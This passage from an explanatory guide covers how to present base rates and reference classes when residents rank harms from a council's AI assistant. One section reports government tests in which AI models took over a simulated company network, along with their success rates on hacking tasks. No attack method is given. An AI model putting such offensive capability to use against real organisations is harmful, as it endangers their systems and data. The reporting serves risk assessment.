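| 0.02 to 0.005 | 1,000 to 4,000 | The range, and that wrong advice is more common |
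| 0.1 to 0.002 | 200 to 10,000 | The range, but no claim about which is more common |
| 0.1 to 0.0005 | 200 to 40,000 | No estimate |
| 0.02 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 200,000 | No estimate, but that wrong advice is more common |

The last row shows that the order can be clear even when the number isn't. When organisers withhold an estimate, they should write "unknown" in its place, because participants could easily mistake a blank for zero.

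## Presenting base rates so that people use them

Suppose the council finds that each year its assistant leaks about one record and gives wrong benefit advice about 200 times. A facilitator shows the residents both figures on a slide, but they have also read about the woman whose medical records went to a stranger, and her story may affect their rankings more than the figures do.

### When a story outweighs a number

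*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on whether statistics or anecdotes are more persuasive. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned their health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when people were less engaged.

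A list of AI harms usually includes both frightening ones, such as leaked medical records, and dull ones, such as website outages. Residents may rely on the story when they judge a frightening harm and on the number when they judge a dull one. Even if the council gave one story and one number for every harm, the stories would probably still raise the frightening harms in the ranking more than the dull ones.

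An earlier manuscript by three of the same researchers, *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), suggests why. In their study, 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. People relied less on the colleague's story when the choice mattered more to them, but relied on it more when the choice mattered more because they felt vulnerable. A facilitator who begins with "Imagine this happened to you" may therefore get people to take the exercise seriously but make them less likely to use the base rates.

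Stories also come to mind more easily than statistics, as Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) report in *Stories, statistics, and memory*. By the time residents fill in their rankings, they may remember the woman's story but not the figures on the slide, so the ranking form should include those figures.

Even people who remember a number may not use it. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, told 277 German students about an invented disease and a vaccine that caused side effects in 5% or 40% of people. The students saw the rate as a percentage and as a grid of 100 icons. They then read 20 online forum posts, of which one (5%) or eight (40%) described side effects, so the rate in the posts sometimes contradicted the stated rate.

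The table shows how strongly each source affected the students' answers. The figures are standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no influence and higher numbers mean more influence.

| Question | Influence of the stated rate | Influence of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| How probable are side effects, in percent? | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| How risky is the vaccine? | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| How risky is the vaccine? (asked after a question about probability) | 0.51 | 0.16 |

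About 96% of the students could repeat the stated rate afterwards. They used it when asked for a probability but relied more on the posts when asked about risk. Ranking harms is much more like rating risk than estimating a probability. The risk ratings also predicted whether students intended to get the vaccine better than the probability estimates did.

A second experiment, with 464 people online, tested some simple remedies. Putting the statistic after the posts instead of before them made no difference, and neither did letting people choose whether to read the posts (78% chose to). As before, asking about probability before risk weakened the posts' influence on risk ratings, from 0.38 to 0.20. The council could copy this by asking residents to write down how often each harm happens, using the figures in front of them, just before they rank the harms.

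These experiments involved one risk at a time, and some groups in the first experiment had only about 25 people, so the size of the benefit for a ranking is uncertain. Stories there raised people's sense of risk more than they lowered it, so a facilitator probably can't cancel out a frightening story by adding a reassuring one.

### Counts in calculations and in simple statements

A frequency format states a chance as a count, such as 3 in 10,000, instead of as a percentage. Counts clearly help when people combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose the council buys a program that flags conversations containing wrong benefit advice. Wrong advice occurs in 0.2% of conversations, and the program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If the program flags a conversation, how likely is the advice to be wrong?

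The question is much easier with natural frequencies, which are counts that all come from the same group:

- Of 10,000 conversations, 20 contain wrong advice, and the program flags 18 of them.
- It also flags 499 of the other 9,980.
- So 18 of the 517 flagged conversations contain wrong advice, or about 3.5%.

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of research on such problems. In the 2017 version, people solved 4% of the problems when the information came as probabilities and 24% when it came as natural frequencies, so about three quarters of the answers were still wrong with the better format. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found in a study of 342 students that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. If residents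 need to know the 3.5%, the organiser should work it out for them. Otherwise, someone who hears that the program flagged 517 conversations may think 517 residents received wrong advice.

People ranking harms usually react to a rate rather than calculate with it, and a count can make a frightening harm more vivid than a percentage does. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged patients to be much more dangerous when they read that 2 out of 10 would be violent than when they read that the chance was 20%. A follow-up paper, *Communicating Violence Risk*, reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely".

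Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the images that counts bring to mind. A reader can picture 20 patients attacking people, while "20% likely" describes one patient who probably won't attack anyone. These clinicians assess risk as part of their job, so an organiser can't assume that experts are unaffected.

Research on health information for the public gives a different result. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to a single probability. Five comparisons of percentages with counts such as 10 in 100 found no significant difference in how likely people thought the event was. But those comparisons didn't measure feelings such as worry, which vivid images should affect most. Replacing a percentage with a count probably changes people's responses little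 for an ordinary side effect and more for a violent attack.

The main danger in a harm ranking is mixing frequencies and percentages. If the council described leaks as "1 in 10,000 residents" and wrong advice as "2% of conversations", residents might picture a victim of a leak but not a victim of wrong advice.

### Different denominators

Changing the denominator can make the same rate look larger. In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi asked people to rate the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death, showing them some death rates per 100 people and others per 10,000. *How to make a risk seem riskier* reports that participants rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice the first. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths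 than to the total number of people.

Betsch and colleagues found no such effect when they compared people who read 4 bad reports out of 10 with people who read 8 out of 20. They suggest that it may appear only when the same person sees both versions, as Yamagishi's participants did and as people ranking harms do. If a list gives the rate of offensive replies as 30 in 100,000 conversations and the rate of wrong advice as 20 in 10,000, a hurried reader may rank offensive replies first, even though wrong advice is nearly seven times as common.

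Writing every rate as "1 in" some number causes a similar problem, because each harm then has its own denominator and a bigger number means a rarer harm. This format also makes the harms seem more likely. Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings in which people thought a chance was higher, or worried more about it, when it was written this way, and six that showed no such effect. Only three changes in presentation had at least moderate evidence of affecting what people did or intended to do: using this format, adding anecdotes, and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.

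Leaving out the denominator makes a number less useful. In an experiment in Japan in April 2023, people who received no statistics put their risk of catching COVID-19 at a median of 4.42%. Those who saw recent infection figures as percentages put it at a median of 1.25%. Estimates from those who saw the figures as plain totals did not differ significantly from estimates from people who saw no statistics. For the same reason, the council's "200 cases a year" needs the number of conversations beside it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends also stating the group and the time period, as in "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

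### Pictographs

A pictograph shows a rate as a grid of icons, with the affected cases in a different colour. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested whether pictographs could reduce people's reliance on anecdotes. Participants imagined that they had angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, and chose a treatment after reading statistics and other patients' stories. In the second of two studies, 27% chose bypass surgery without a pictograph and 40% chose it with one. Fagerlin and colleagues interpreted the increase as a sign that people were relying less on the anecdotes. A quiz about the trade-off between the treatments had no effect: 27% chose bypass after the quiz and 28% chose it without the quiz.

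So a picture of the numbers helped more than making people answer questions about them. But the German students also saw a pictograph, and the forum posts still affected their risk ratings more than the stated rate did.

Pictographs may work partly because they are easier to understand. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of decisions about breast cancer and high blood pressure, participants found icons easier than written counts and were better at telling different probabilities apart with them. That should help people rank harms, since they need to notice when one harm is more common than another.

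A full grid shows both the affected cases and the unaffected ones. If the organiser leaves out the unaffected cases, the reader sees only the affected ones. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, investigated whether this omission was why some graphs made people more eager to avoid a risk than numbers did. In the studies that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, pictures of the affected cases alone often made a chance seem larger than full grids did, though half of the comparisons showed no difference.

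Their review also found that a full grid tended to make a chance seem smaller if it replaced a number, but made almost no difference if it appeared beside one. The council should therefore keep the number and add the grid. Very rare harms need large grids, since a rate of 3 in 10,000 takes 100 rows of 100 dots. All the grids should be the same size, or they will reintroduce the denominator problem.

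### When the outcome is frightening

Even a clear display may do little to reduce the probability neglect that Sunstein described. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. A change from no chance to a small chance affects them strongly, but further changes in probability affect them less than they should.

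In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when both had a 1% chance. Cutting both chances by the same amount shouldn't reverse anyone's preference, so the researchers concluded that the low probability had reduced the appeal of the money much more than that of the kiss.

This result did not replicate in a later experiment with 7,218 people, where 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. An organiser shouldn't rely on the original experiment or assume that emotion makes base rates useless.

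Experiments with unpleasant outcomes provide better evidence for the broader idea and are more relevant to harms. In one, people gambled with real bad smells and with the amounts of money they would pay to avoid those smells. They were less sensitive to the probabilities when the stakes were smells. The facilitator can check for this by asking a resident who dreads leaks whether she would still rank them first if they were ten times rarer. If she would, whether because she neglects probability or because she follows a rule, a better chart is unlikely to change her ranking.

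### One rate in five forms

Suppose a chatbot gives offensive replies in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. A slide could show this invented rate in any of the following forms. The effect given for each form is a prediction from the research above, most of which is about medical risks.

| Form | What it is likely to do |
|---|---|
| 0.03% of conversations | Seems about as likely as the count, but is hard to picture. Some people may misread the decimal. |
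| 3 in 10,000 conversations | Is easy to compare with other harms per 10,000. Can make a frightening harm more vivid, because people picture three victims. |
| 1 in 3,333 conversations | Often makes the harm seem more likely. Is awkward to compare with "1 in 500". |
| 300 in 1,000,000 conversations | Can make the harm seem more common if the other harms have smaller denominators. |
| A grid of 10,000 dots, 3 of them coloured | Shows how many conversations go well, and may weaken the pull of a story. Three coloured dots on their own would probably make the harm seem more common. |

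Replacing the number with a word such as "rare" is worse than any of these. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than those who saw both words and numbers. The difference was largest for low probabilities, and most harms from a council's chatbot would have low probabilities. Extra decimal places don't help either. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which more digits made a chance seem larger, so "0.0314%" could worry people more than "0.03%" while giving a false impression of precision.

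### A recommended display

A plain table of counts with the same denominator for every harm is the best choice for most rankings. The denominator should be large enough that the rarest harm has at least one case, so that nobody has to compare 20 with 0.1. If the council's assistant has 100,000 conversations a year, the residents' table might look like the one below. The figures are invented, though the range for wrong advice comes from the earlier example in which staff checked 500 conversations.

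| Harm | Cases per 100,000 conversations (about one year) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong benefit advice | 100 to 360 | Staff check of 500 random benefit conversations |
| Gives an offensive reply | 20 to 40 | Staff check of conversations that users reported, adjusted for unreported cases |
| Shows a record to a stranger | 1 to 5 | Complaints, adjusted for unreported cases |
| Scammers pose as the assistant | Unknown | No reliable record |

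Residents can compare the rows directly because every row uses the same denominator, 100,000 conversations. That is about a year's use, so the counts are also approximate yearly totals. However, the shared denominator hides how the risk is distributed. Only 10,000 of the conversations are about housing benefit, so a tenant who asks about it has a 1% to 3.6% chance of getting wrong advice, ten times the rate across all conversations. The council can give this figure in a note for people considering fairness, but it should then give the equivalent figure for the other harms where it has one.

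Showing the range discourages people from reading too much into small differences. Showing the source lets them see that the first figure comes from a random sample and the third depends partly on guesswork. But naming a good source probably won't make people rely less on stories. In one experiment, 265 people read that the rate of vaccine side effects was 20%, then read forum posts. Telling them the statistical data were reliable or unreliable did not change how much the posts influenced their sense of risk.

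Every harm should have the same amount of space, type size and colours. Putting leaks in red because they are serious would draw attention to a harm that is already salient. If the council uses pictographs, it should give one to every harm that has a number. A harm with an unknown rate should have an empty frame of the same size marked "unknown".

The table should contain no example cases unless every harm has one. A single sentence about the woman with the leaked records could lead residents to give the estimated rates much less weight. Residents need to know what a typical case is like when they score severity, so the council can describe one for each harm at that point, using about the same number of words for each. Some public ranking exercises use fuller summary sheets for a similar purpose.

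Residents then need a reason to look at the table. The facilitator can ask them to copy the range for each harm onto their ranking form, or write "unknown", before ranking the harms. The German experiments suggest that this task could matter more than whether the number comes before or after the story.

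## Reference-class prompts and harms without a record

The council's table gives a rate only where someone has counted cases. When a system is new, or nobody has yet seen a harm happen, an organiser can use a reference-class prompt. The organiser asks people to start with the rate for a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and then adjust it.

Suppose the council wants its assistant to answer questions about disability benefits as well as housing benefit. A resident who has to guess how often it will give wrong advice could fill in three lines, here with invented figures:

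1. Name a class of comparable cases: "Other councils' chatbots answering questions about disability benefits."
2. Find the rate in that class: "Staff checked 600 conversations and found wrong advice in 30, or 5%."
3. Adjust for differences you can state: "Our assistant will use more recent guidance, so I'd say 4%."

A resident who considers the assistant before the reference class will probably think of ways it could go wrong, and the ones in the news will come to mind first. If she begins with the class, she also has to count the 570 conversations in which nothing went wrong. Writing down the reason for an adjustment lets other people challenge it.

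### Inside and outside views

The reference-class prompt comes from the distinction between the inside view and the outside view that Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) drew in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Someone taking the inside view predicts from the plans and details of the case at hand, while someone taking the outside view starts with how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

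Kahneman had seen the difference in 1976, when he was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. The team estimated that it would need another 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view's accuracy in this case was surely a fluke. The more useful lesson for an organiser is that the expert knew the figures but didn't use them until someone asked.

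People usually adjust too far from the class. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2013), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, give a formula for limiting the adjustment:

estimate = class average + r × (first guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between a person's past guesses and what happened, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If a planner guesses that a railway will cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is $5.2 billion. If a resident guesses that the assistant will be wrong 10% of the time and the rate for the reference class is 5%, the corrected estimate is 8% with the same r and 6% with an r of 0.2. Hardly anyone has a track record of guessing rates of harm from AI, so a low r is safer.

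### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, a research team called the Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to forecast events that mattered to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The team gave some volunteers, chosen at random, up to an hour of training on reference classes, also called comparison classes, and other techniques, such as averaging several estimates.

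The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Year | Without training | With training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

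The training clearly helped, but it's less clear that comparison classes were the reason. In the first year, other volunteers took a course on thinking through best and worst cases, which improved scores by 11% even though comparison classes weren't among its principles. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked comparison classes made more accurate forecasts (Chang et al., 2016). *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) calls this evidence "far from decisive", because people often misremember how they reached a judgement.

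Karvetski and colleagues instead trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster wrote about what Kim does when he feels ignored. Another began a comparison class by writing that the last known launch of that type was in 2017.

Forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers and 0.32 in the Good Judgment data, so the use of comparison classes accounted for about 3% and 10% of the variance in accuracy. Weighing opposing arguments correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.20 and 0.28. More accurate forecasters also wrote more about the past.

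Skilled forecasters may simply be the kind of people who look up past cases. Training raised the program's comparison-class score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers controlled for text length. Comparison classes therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the training's benefit.

These studies measured forecasts, not harm rankings. The Good Judgment volunteers could choose their questions and see their scores, and about two thirds had some graduate education. Residents who rank harms get no such feedback. The prompt will probably improve their estimates of how often a harm happens, but we can't tell from the tournaments how much it would reduce the distortion in their rankings.

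### Choosing the class

The prompt's main weakness is that someone has to choose the class. Kahneman defended the outside view only when the class is "properly chosen", and Karvetski and colleagues warn against crude classes that group dissimilar cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a class that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable. An organiser can rarely have both, because restricting the class to more similar cases leaves fewer of them.

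The choice of reference class can change an estimate substantially. In 2004, reviewers estimated the cost of a tram line in Edinburgh from a class of 46 rail projects. To give a project an even chance of staying within budget, British guidance added 40% to the cost of a railway but only 15% to the cost of a road. The rail figure raised the tram's base cost from £255 million to £357 million, while the road figure would have raised it to about £293 million. Rail was probably the better class, but many trams also run along roads.

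The council could justify using at least three reference classes for wrong advice about disability benefits. It expects 5,000 conversations a year on the subject. All the figures are invented.

| Reference class | What it has in common with the new service | Wrong advice found | Rate | Cases expected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant on housing benefit | The system and the residents | 10 of 500 | 2% | 100 |
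| Other councils' chatbots on disability benefits | The subject and the type of system | 30 of 600 | 5% | 250 |
| The council's phone staff on disability benefits | The subject and the residents | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 400 |

A resident who already wants this harm ranked near the top could pick the phone staff as the reference class, and a manager who wants to launch the service could pick the housing benefit record. To prevent this, the organiser should ask people to choose and justify their classes before they see any rates.

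The result is simplest to report as a range of 100 to 400 cases a year. Allowing for chance in the samples widens it to about 50 to 500. Even the wider range is above the 20 to 40 offensive replies in the council's table, so residents can treat wrong advice about disability benefits as the more common harm. But the range overlaps with the 100 to 360 cases of wrong advice about housing benefit, so they can't say which kind of wrong advice is more common.

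Someone who has to plan staffing may need a single number. The group could weight the other councils' chatbots at 50%, the assistant's own record at 30% and the phone staff at 20%, which gives a rate of 4.7%, or 235 cases. The organiser should still show the range beside it, because the average doesn't show how much the classes differ. If everyone agrees after discussion that one class is a poor match, dropping it is better than averaging it in.

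### The rule of three

Sometimes people search a suitable class and find no cases of the harm. This doesn't mean the rate is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the side effects of treatments, recommends the rule of three for samples of more than 30:

upper limit of the 95% confidence interval = 3 ÷ number of trials

If a harm has not occurred in 300 trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 1%. When a harm has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3 ÷ n. At a true rate of 1%, 300 trials would produce no cases about 4.9% of the time.

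If council staff check 500 record look-ups and find no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.6%. The assistant looks up 40,000 records a year, so there could still be as many as 240 leaks a year. Staff would have to check 30,000 look-ups without finding a leak to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, or four leaks a year.

The limit also depends on how well people looked. If the staff's check catches only half of all leaks, the limit doubles. The council can't treat a lack of complaints as 40,000 successful look-ups, because most residents would never know about a leak. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that if 99% of a city's population report no burglaries, that is much better evidence than if only 10% do.

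Drug regulators prefer the rule of three to counts of spontaneous reports, which have some of the same gaps as AI incident databases. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody observed in trials look more common than they are. The same could happen in a harm ranking. A harm that never occurred in 100 trials has an upper limit of 3%, or 3,000 in 100,000 conversations. If residents read that limit as an estimate, they would think the harm was far more common than wrong benefit advice, which people have found.

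### When the system changes between trials

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of producing the harm. That is reasonable for 300 conversations with the same chatbot, but not if the company replaces the underlying model halfway through.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI didn't plant a way in for the model, which starts with a connection to the network but no login details and has to take control of the research systems.

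Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

If Sol had failed 300 times, the rule would have put its chance of success below about 1%. That might well have been correct for Sol, but it would have been useless for predicting what the next model could do. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put its chance of success in this test at 78% or higher.

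Expert judgement didn't do much better. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat the test. Earlier tests that no model had yet passed might have been a more useful reference class. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but AISI later found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The same model was the first to complete an earlier simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Estimating a rate would also require counting the tests that no model has passed, but these examples do show that a run of failures can end abruptly.

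Trials also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covers AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

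The December result isn't a base rate for attacks on real organisations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection, but nobody was responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But his agency advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

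In a harm ranking, the organiser should record beside every "no cases found" which model the council tested and when. If the supplier changes the model, the council can keep the old result as history, but it needs new trials before using the rule of three again.

### Harms that have never happened

Base rates could keep people from giving too much weight to vivid harms they remember, but could also lead them to neglect harms that would be unprecedented. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all past experience, though they expect this to be rare for building projects. It is a bigger problem for AI, where some of the harms people fear most, such as a catastrophe that kills millions, have no precedent.

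The priority formula shows how much this matters. In the national benefits service example, the small payment mistakes had a priority of 20,000. A hypothetical catastrophe, C, as bad as 3,000 lasting injuries, would have a severity of 3,000,000.

| Chance of C in a year | Priority of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, because it has never happened | 0 | Payment mistakes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Payment mistakes |
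| 1% | 30,000 | C |

Entering zero for a harm with no record assumes, without evidence, that it won't happen. But entering the upper limit from a small number of trials could be just as misleading, because people could then rank almost any catastrophe first by imagining it to be severe enough. The organiser therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the harm having happened.

Capability tests are one source of evidence about harms that have no record. A clean record may mean that attackers tried and failed, that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed. If attackers had been failing because models weren't good enough, a test can show that models now are. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore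 tested its safeguards more heavily before release, without waiting for an attack.

Tests measure what a model can do, not how often people will use it to do harm. They also bring back the problem of choosing a reference class. GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy every time, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of complete attack scenarios. On challenges that used real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, "elite" group. Any of these rates could be the right comparison for an attack on the council's network. Even with an agreed rate, the council would have to multiply it by the number of attempted attacks, which it doesn't know.

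Near misses can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Suppose the assistant fetches the wrong person's record 200 times a year, but a second check has always stopped it from showing the record, so the council has no leaks to count. If engineers test the check with 3,000 deliberately wrong records and it misses 30, its failure rate is 1%, and the council should expect about two leaks a year. Near misses can also come from testing. AISI published a technical incident report on behaviour it had found in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, so that people could address the behaviour before more capable models are widely used.

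Near misses are most useful when a harm requires several safeguards to fail and someone can test each one. They are less useful for a catastrophe with no known path to it. Organisations that look hardest for near misses will also find the most.

### Ranking harms with and without a record

The organiser can also ask people to rank harms with a record separately from harms without one, so that they don't have to compare 200 counted cases with a harm that has no count. For harms with a record, participants use base rates, severity and value weights. For the others, they consider how bad the harm would be, the evidence from capability tests and near misses, and which safeguards would have to fail. Sunstein's exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability applies to these harms, so a participant who concentrates on the worst outcome isn't necessarily making a mistake.

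Whether a harm has a record depends partly on how the list describes it. Engadget reports that some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were disrupted for days after an AI-powered hack. "An AI-assisted attack disrupts a benefits service" therefore has a record, but "An AI model takes over a well-protected network without human help" may have none outside tests.

A missing number can also have several causes, and the organiser should tell participants which one applies.

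| Situation | Example | What to tell participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases probably exist, but nobody counts them | Scammers pose as the assistant | "Unknown, but probably happens" |
| People checked comparable trials and found none | No leaks in 30,000 checked look-ups | "None found; could be as high as 1 in 10,000" |
| The system has changed since the trials | The supplier installs a new model | "None found with the old model; unknown for the new one" |
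| No comparable trials exist | A catastrophe without precedent | "No rate", with any test results and near misses |

Scams in which someone poses as the assistant belong with the recorded harms, even without a figure for how often they happen, because people have good reason to think they do. Otherwise, people would class an ordinary harm as speculative only because it is poorly recorded.

The council can't work out from separate rankings how to divide its money between the two groups. It could ask each resident to split 100 points between preventing harms that already happen and guarding against those that haven't happened yet, and to give a reason. The split depends on values as well as evidence, and asking residents for it openly is better than basing it on past counts, which are zero for every harm in the second group.

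## Warnings, reflection and training

The council can also try to change how residents think about the harms, which requires no new data. Its options, from cheapest to most expensive, are to warn residents about availability bias, ask them for counter-examples, take them through a structured reflection, or train them in advance.

The success rate of past attempts to correct biased judgements gives a starting estimate for new ones. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) reviewed 87 studies of attempts to correct biased judgements about health, and 60 were at least partly successful. An earlier version of the review, *Debiasing Medical Judgments and Decision-Making* (2016), covered 67 experiments, in which 27 interventions worked completely and 17 partly.

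These rates are probably too optimistic, because researchers are more likely to publish successes. They are also only a rough guide to availability bias, because most of the studies dealt with other biases, mainly over-optimism, framing and base-rate neglect.

### Warnings about availability

A warning can be a single sentence, such as "Harms you have seen in the news may be rarer than they seem." Warnings made almost no difference when Lichtenstein and colleagues tried them in 1978. Similarly, courses on bias made doctors more aware of it but didn't reduce diagnostic errors in any study that measured them, according to *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020).

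People may assume a warning about bias is meant for someone else. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 students of risk. On average, both groups thought they were less biased than other people. These self-assessments had no detectable relationship with how biased their answers were.

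People can recognise a bias and still show it. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video about biases with a computer game that took about an hour and gave players feedback on their own mistakes. In one experiment, people who watched the video did better on a test of recognising biases, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59 for those who played the game. But the game reduced biased answers more, by 46% compared with 19% for the video.

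Even a resident who takes the warning seriously might overcorrect by moving every harm she has read about down her list, including some that really are common.

### Asking for counter-examples

Another easy method is to ask people why their first view might be wrong. This can backfire if the organiser asks for too many reasons.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested this on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most learned who had won, then estimated how likely they would have considered that outcome if nobody had told them. Before answering, some had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

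| Group | Average probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, asked for two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew who won, asked for ten | 68% |

Asking for ten reasons did not reduce the bias more than asking for two, as it should have if only the content of the reasons mattered. People asked for ten rated the difficulty of the task at 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked for two. As in the assertiveness experiment, they seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence, in this case that the other side had few ways to win.

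The same could happen in a harm ranking. Suppose a facilitator asks a resident who put leaks first for ten reasons why wrong benefit advice might matter more. She thinks of four and gets stuck. Those four reasons count against her ranking, but the difficulty of finding more makes her surer of it. The organiser should therefore ask for only as many reasons as people can think of easily, which is probably one or two for most people.

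The benefit of asking for two reasons is uncertain. The students who listed two gave a slightly lower probability than those who listed none, but the difference wasn't significant. People may also find it harder to think of two reasons for an unfamiliar harm than for a war they have just read about. An organiser can check this by asking a few people to try the question and rate its difficulty.

Giving people another explanation for the difficulty may also help. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among those who blamed the difficulty on their lack of knowledge. A form could truthfully state that many people find the question hard because they rarely hear about some of these harms.

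An organiser could use the effect by asking residents for ten reasons in favour of their first choice. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, listing many thoughts about the known outcome had the opposite effect to listing many alternatives. But the request would weaken people's support for a harm whether or not it deserved first place, so it would replace one distortion with another.

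### Reminding people what they are judging

People asked for a probability often answer an easier question, such as how closely a person fits a stereotype. Lee (2019), in *An indirect debiasing method*, tested whether bringing probability to mind would reduce this. The study used a technique called priming, in which words such as "probability" and "ratio" flashed on a screen for 20 milliseconds each, too briefly for students to notice.

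In one experiment, students read that 17.6% of the people in a group were professors. They then read a description of one member who sounded like a professor and estimated the chance that this person was one, while having to remember a two-digit or nine-digit number.

| Number to remember | Average estimate without priming | Average estimate with priming |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 80% | 51% |
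| Nine digits | 75% | 75% |

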